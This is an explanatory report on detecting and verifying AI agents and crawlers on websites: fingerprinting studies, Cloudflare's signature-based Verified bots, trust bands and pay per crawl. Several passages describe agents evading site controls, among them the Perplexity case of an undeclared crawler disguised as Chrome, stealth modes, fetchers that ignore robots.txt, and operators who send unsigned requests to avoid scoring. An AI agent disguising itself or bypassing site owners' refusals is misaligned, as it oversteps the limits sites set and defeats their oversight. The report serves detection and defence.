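To detect agents that don't sign their requests, a site has to rely on traces they happen to leave. Two studies from 2026 found that current agents are easy to tell apart under test conditions, but neither shows how often the same methods would mistake a person for a bot on a busy website.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website for *FP-Agent* where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They ran seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, about 1,000 times each, and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. The site recorded details of each visitor's browser, such as fonts and screen size, and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

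They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false identifications, with 1 being a perfect score. Browser details alone scored 0.82, mainly because three of the agents could look identical on the same computer. Behaviour alone scored 0.999, and the two together scored 1. The agents often behaved mechanically. Their mouse pointers jumped straight to where they clicked, while the students' moved across the page. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields directly instead of typing.

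The near-perfect scores depend on training the classifier on the same tasks it is tested on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, and between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser details added. With both kinds of data, its accuracy levelled off after about a minute, and a quick agent may have finished by then.

Wang and colleagues also tried the agents against Cloudflare's free bot controls, which fully blocked only one of the seven, Manus. Their own classifier detected all seven. The comparison favours the classifier, which they had trained on the same agents and website, and it leaves out Cloudflare's paid products. Still, site owners shouldn't expect the free controls to block browsing agents.

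Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, looked only at technical traces that a site can collect on a single visit, without watching behaviour. They gathered 1,383 visits in January and February 2026 from six AI agents, several older automation tools, and people using ordinary browsers. They then trained classifiers to name the tool behind each visit, leaving out simple scrapers that don't run a browser:

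| Traces used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IP address and network | 0.596 |
| TLS, meaning how the software sets up the encrypted connection | 0.454 |
| IP and TLS together | 0.806 |
| Browser details | 0.931 |
| All of these | 0.993 |

Agents that run in the cloud were easiest to recognise because each company tends to reuse the same setup. Both studies found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. An agent on the user's own computer shares that person's network and often their browser, so IP and TLS traces are of little help in identifying it. Some agents have a "stealth" mode meant to hide automation, but it often created odd combinations of settings that made them easier to spot.

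Browser details did better in the study by Fayolle and colleagues than in the one by Wang and colleagues, perhaps because the two teams tested different agents and recorded different details. Both studies used narrow samples of people. Wang and colleagues used undergraduates at one university, and all the human visits in the study by Fayolle and colleagues came from two Linux laptops. Real visitors have far more varied devices and habits, and some use assistive software that may fill in forms or move the pointer in unusual ways.

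The results may also become outdated quickly, because developers can change an agent's screen size or add mouse movements much more easily than an impostor can forge a signature. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during their four months of work. The classifier in *FP-Agent* also can't identify agents it wasn't trained on.

This kind of detection can flag people who have done nothing wrong. AWS WAF, for example, can detect browser extensions that help with automation, but it flags everyone who has one installed, even if they aren't using it. AWS suggests that sites might show these visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them.

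## Using a verified identity to hold bots to account

Besides logging, limiting, allowing or blocking an operator's requests, a site that has verified the signatures can charge for them.

A site that limits requests by IP address counts each machine separately, so a crawler running on a thousand machines can send a thousand times what the site meant to allow. If all the machines sign with keys from one directory, the site can count their requests together. It can also use its logs of all the operator's signed requests as evidence for a complaint.

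News publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School cited in PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. The drop was visible in data on human visitors. A site that can reliably tell crawlers apart can at least choose which ones to block.

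On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare introduced pay per crawl, which lets sites charge crawlers for access to their pages. When a crawler requests a page, the reply has status code 402, "Payment Required", and a header with the price. The crawler can repeat the request with a header that accepts the price. Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. The crawler has to sign its requests, because otherwise anyone could run up a bill in another company's name. If the operator has no billing account with Cloudflare, the crawler can't pay and is effectively blocked.

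In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets for agents. Manic (2026) writes in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that the wallets extend paid access from crawlers to any caller and any resource, and that identity is optional. Making identity optional is reasonable if the caller pays on the spot, because the site then doesn't need to bill anyone later.

### Which bots Cloudflare recognises

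Cloudflare has published a list of verified bots since 2022, and it began accepting signatures as proof of identity on the day it introduced pay per crawl. At the end of August 2025, it added a separate class, signed agents, for software that many people direct. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own Browser Rendering could be a signed agent but not a verified bot, because customers decide what it does. The company's URL Scanner qualified as a verified bot because a single team directs it.

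Cloudflare merged signed agents into its Verified class on 1 July 2026, and a label now shows the difference. "Direct" means only the operator can send requests as this bot. "Intermediary" means a wide range of end users can. The label is important because an Intermediary with an honest operator may still have some dishonest users.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, last updated on the day of the merger, gives two conditions for Verified status:

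- **Honest identification.** The bot must declare who it is in a way that Cloudflare can check. A signature will do, but so will reverse DNS, or a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent.
- **Non-abusive conduct.** The bot must obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable request rate, and not attack sites or evade their owners' preferences.

Cloudflare removes services that break its requirements, and it gives six examples. Three are traffic that doesn't match a service's stated purpose, unpatched vulnerabilities, and AI crawlers that ignore the crawl-delay line in robots.txt, which asks bots to wait between requests. Crawl-delay isn't part of RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, so a crawler could follow the standard and still break Cloudflare's requirements. The other three examples concern IP addresses, such as listing addresses that other services also use. None of the six covers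 a stolen signing key, so the list probably needs updating for bots that identify themselves by signature.

Verified status also no longer gets a bot through Cloudflare automatically. Since the July changes, access depends on the bot's category, as The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* explains. BotBase, Cloudflare's database of known bots, lists these categories and also records whether a bot links to pages or reproduces them in full. A site can therefore admit a Verified search crawler and block a Verified crawler that collects training data.

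Using a verified identity to hold a bot to account works badly when one crawler collects pages for both search and AI training. The site can identify the crawler and watch every request it makes, but can't see what the company does with a page afterwards. In September 2026 Cloudflare introduced an "Accountable" designation for such crawlers, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the designation as a way for sites to stay in search results while disallowing AI training. The designation presumably depends on the companies using the pages only as they have promised.

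### Checking conduct after approval

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the new identity systems for agents will help a site identify an agent but not decide whether to let it in. Cloudflare accepts much of this. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, which Cloudflare published on 16 October 2026, describes a system that keeps evaluating bots after approving them.

The system measures whether a bot obeys each site's robots.txt over time and how it reacts to status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which a site sends to get a client to slow down. According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds ongoing behavior checks to Verified Bot status* (2026), an automated summary of the announcement, the system records whether the bot slows down, pauses or continues at the same rate.

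Cloudflare combines the results into a "trust band", a range that shows how consistently the bot respects sites' preferences. It plans to publish the bands on Radar and later let customers set a minimum band for the Verified bots they admit. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the system was already running inside Cloudflare in October, but the company gave no launch date. Until it publishes the bands, outsiders can't tell how many Verified bots break the rules.

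Cloudflare is well placed to measure this because it handles traffic for many sites and can compare a bot's requests with each site's rules. It will still have to allow for caching delays, because RFC 9309 lets crawlers use a saved copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours. A bot that fetches a page an hour after the site disallowed it may have done nothing wrong.

A larger weakness is that the band can include only traffic that Cloudflare attributes to the bot. An operator could sign its well-behaved requests and send the rest unsigned, with an ordinary browser's User-Agent.

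### Perplexity and the undeclared crawler

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing much the same. Customers had complained that Perplexity still got content from their sites after they disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them. Cloudflare set up new domains that no search engine had indexed and barred all bots from them in robots.txt. When it asked Perplexity about the domains, the answers contained details from their pages.

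Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from an apparently ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare estimated that this undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared ones. Cloudflare removed Perplexity's bot from its verified list.

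Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic. It said the millions of requests came from Browserbase, whose browsers it used only occasionally. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question differs from crawling, because the user asked for that page and Perplexity doesn't store it for training.

Perplexity's reply casts more doubt on the daily estimate than on the test. The estimate depended on how Cloudflare attributed traffic across its whole network, so Cloudflare could have inflated it by counting another company's requests as Perplexity's. In the test, Cloudflare asked Perplexity about new, unindexed domains. Nobody else had an obvious reason to visit them at that time, so a fetcher working for Perplexity probably read those pages.

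Signatures would have helped only partly. If Browserbase had signed the disputed requests, the signature would have identified Browserbase, not the customer using the browser. An undeclared crawler wouldn't have signed its requests, so Cloudflare had to detect it by setting a trap and examining the traces it left.

### Known agents that ignore robots.txt

Google openly names Google-Agent and signs some of its requests, but classes it as a user-triggered fetcher. Google says these fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a person asked for the fetch.

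There is a fair argument for Google's position. RFC 9309 addresses "crawlers", and nobody expects a person's browser to read robots.txt before opening a page. A shop that bars crawlers from its product pages probably doesn't mean to bar a customer whose agent is comparing prices. But one instruction to an agent can set off dozens of fetches, far more than the person would have made, and the site bears the load without getting a human reader. Fetchers of this kind evidently reach pages that sites have disallowed. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found that the share in Europe was 15%, according to PPC Land.

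Cloudflare's rules don't settle the question. They require Verified bots to obey robots.txt, give user-driven agents as an example of Verified bots, and make no exception for them. Read literally, they would exclude any agent that follows Google's policy. (The same page still names Perplexity-User, Perplexity's user-triggered fetcher, as an example in one of its older categories, which may just be out of date.)

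Perplexity's defence is close to Google's policy, but a site can more easily block an agent that identifies itself. A line in robots.txt is only a request, but a site can enforce it with a firewall rule if it knows which agent is calling. The rule should also cover Google's published IP addresses to catch Google-Agent's unsigned requests. A site can't write a rule that names a disguised crawler, because it doesn't know which crawler is calling.

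### Holding one user to account

Blocking a whole agent is a poor response to one bad user. If someone uses a popular agent to test stolen passwords on a shop's login page, the signature identifies only the agent's operator, and blocking the agent would also turn away every honest customer who uses it. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argued in its post of 5 November 2026 that sites need to be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" users who come through an agent, just as they would users who come directly.

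One possibility is for the operator to pass on information about the user. Cloudflare is experimenting with the Forwarded header, which RFC 7239 defined for proxies. In its usual form it gives the IP address of the original client:

```
Forwarded: for=192.0.2.60
```

A site could then limit or block that address without affecting the agent's other users. Anyone can write this header, so the site should believe it only if it comes from an operator it trusts, preferably with a signature that covers the header. Even then, the site relies on the operator to fill in the header truthfully.

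The header also raises a privacy concern. An agent running in the cloud normally hides its user's IP address from the sites it visits. Forwarding the address would reveal the user's rough location and help sites link visits by the same household. RFC 7239 allows an invented label in place of the address, such as `for=_user7`. An operator could give each user a different label for every site. Each site could then recognise a repeat offender, but sites couldn't easily combine their records. Cloudflare's page on Verified bots doesn't specify what information its experiment forwards.

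Cloudflare's other method, the Hashed User ID, needs nothing from the agent's operator. When someone logs in to a site, Cloudflare converts the main credential they enter, such as a username, into an opaque string that is unique to that site. The site can then use a firewall rule to block that string, which stops one account without affecting the agent's other users. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*, the method was available as of June 2026 to Enterprise customers of its bot management service, and each site had to turn it on.

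The Hashed User ID works only where people log in, so it doesn't help a news site whose articles anyone can read. A banned user can also open another account. If a thief takes over a customer's account, a rule blocking its ID locks out the customer too, unless the rule also specifies the agent the thief is using.

It reduces privacy less than forwarding an IP address does, because the user has already given the login to the site, and two sites can't match their strings. But the site, not its users, decides whether to turn it on, and it allows quite detailed records. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), another automated summary, describes account pages that show which agents have acted for each customer. A fraud analyst can use them to spot an unfamiliar agent, but they also record how honest customers use AI over time.

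Cloudflare and browser makers are also working on anonymous tokens. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes a Private Access Control Token, which a site could issue to a person it already knows from a login or past purchases. The token is attached to the person's browser and vouches for them without naming them, as TechRadar's *Web browsers and Cloudflare team up to authenticate human traffic* explains. This could help an honest user's agent gain access to a site. It seems less useful after something has gone wrong, because the less a token reveals, the harder it is for a site to link it to an earlier offence.

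For risky actions, a site may do better to limit the action than to identify the user more closely. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends checking the operator's signature and what the user has permitted. He also recommends capping spending, asking the user to confirm anything unusual, and providing a way to undo actions. Caps, confirmations and undo still work when an agent uses the user's own browser and the site can't tell that software is clicking.

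### Who decides which signatures count

Cloudflare's recognition depends on registration and approval, though the protocol requires neither. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, written before Cloudflare merged its two classes, objects that this makes the programme "centralized and curated". Operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare delists bots that go quiet. Agent Community calls this quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web, and considers both descriptions true. (Cloudflare's July 2026 conditions don't mention a minimum volume.)

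The obvious reply is that Cloudflare doesn't control the protocol. Any site can verify a signature, and anyone can publish a list of bots they trust. In October 2025 Cloudflare itself raised the problem of how a site without the reach of a large network would find the keys of known crawlers. Its engineers proposed a registry format, in which a registry is simply a list of web addresses. One for two invented bots might be:

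```
https://goodbot.example/agent-card
https://archive.example/agent-card
```

Each address leads to a card with the operator's public keys. The card can also include the operator's name and contact details, the bot's name in robots.txt, and the request rate a site should expect. A library association could publish a list of archiving crawlers, and a small site could adopt it without asking Cloudflare.

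Suppose a student writes a crawler that checks web pages for accessibility problems and signs every request correctly. A site that verifies signatures itself can recognise the crawler on its first visit, and a registry could help other such sites find it. So the reply is right about the protocol. But the student writes the crawler's card, and could promise on it to obey robots.txt and then ignore the file. Sites therefore have to trust that whoever compiled the registry checked the crawler's conduct, which is the part of Cloudflare's programme that takes the most work.

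The registry also doesn't help the student with sites that rely on Cloudflare's verdict. To admit the crawler before Cloudflare approves it, a site owner would have to make an exception or check it themselves. Few owners of small sites are likely to do either for an unknown crawler, and roughly a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare. The student may also have to register with Akamai and other networks, each with its own rules.

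The objection is therefore strongest against Cloudflare's defaults. Cloudflare could weaken the objection by accepting other organisations' registries or letting customers choose which ones to trust. It already makes its directory public, so other sites can use or dispute its judgements. But it has an interest in those judgements, since it sells access to sites through pay per crawl and lists its own bots in the same directory as others'.
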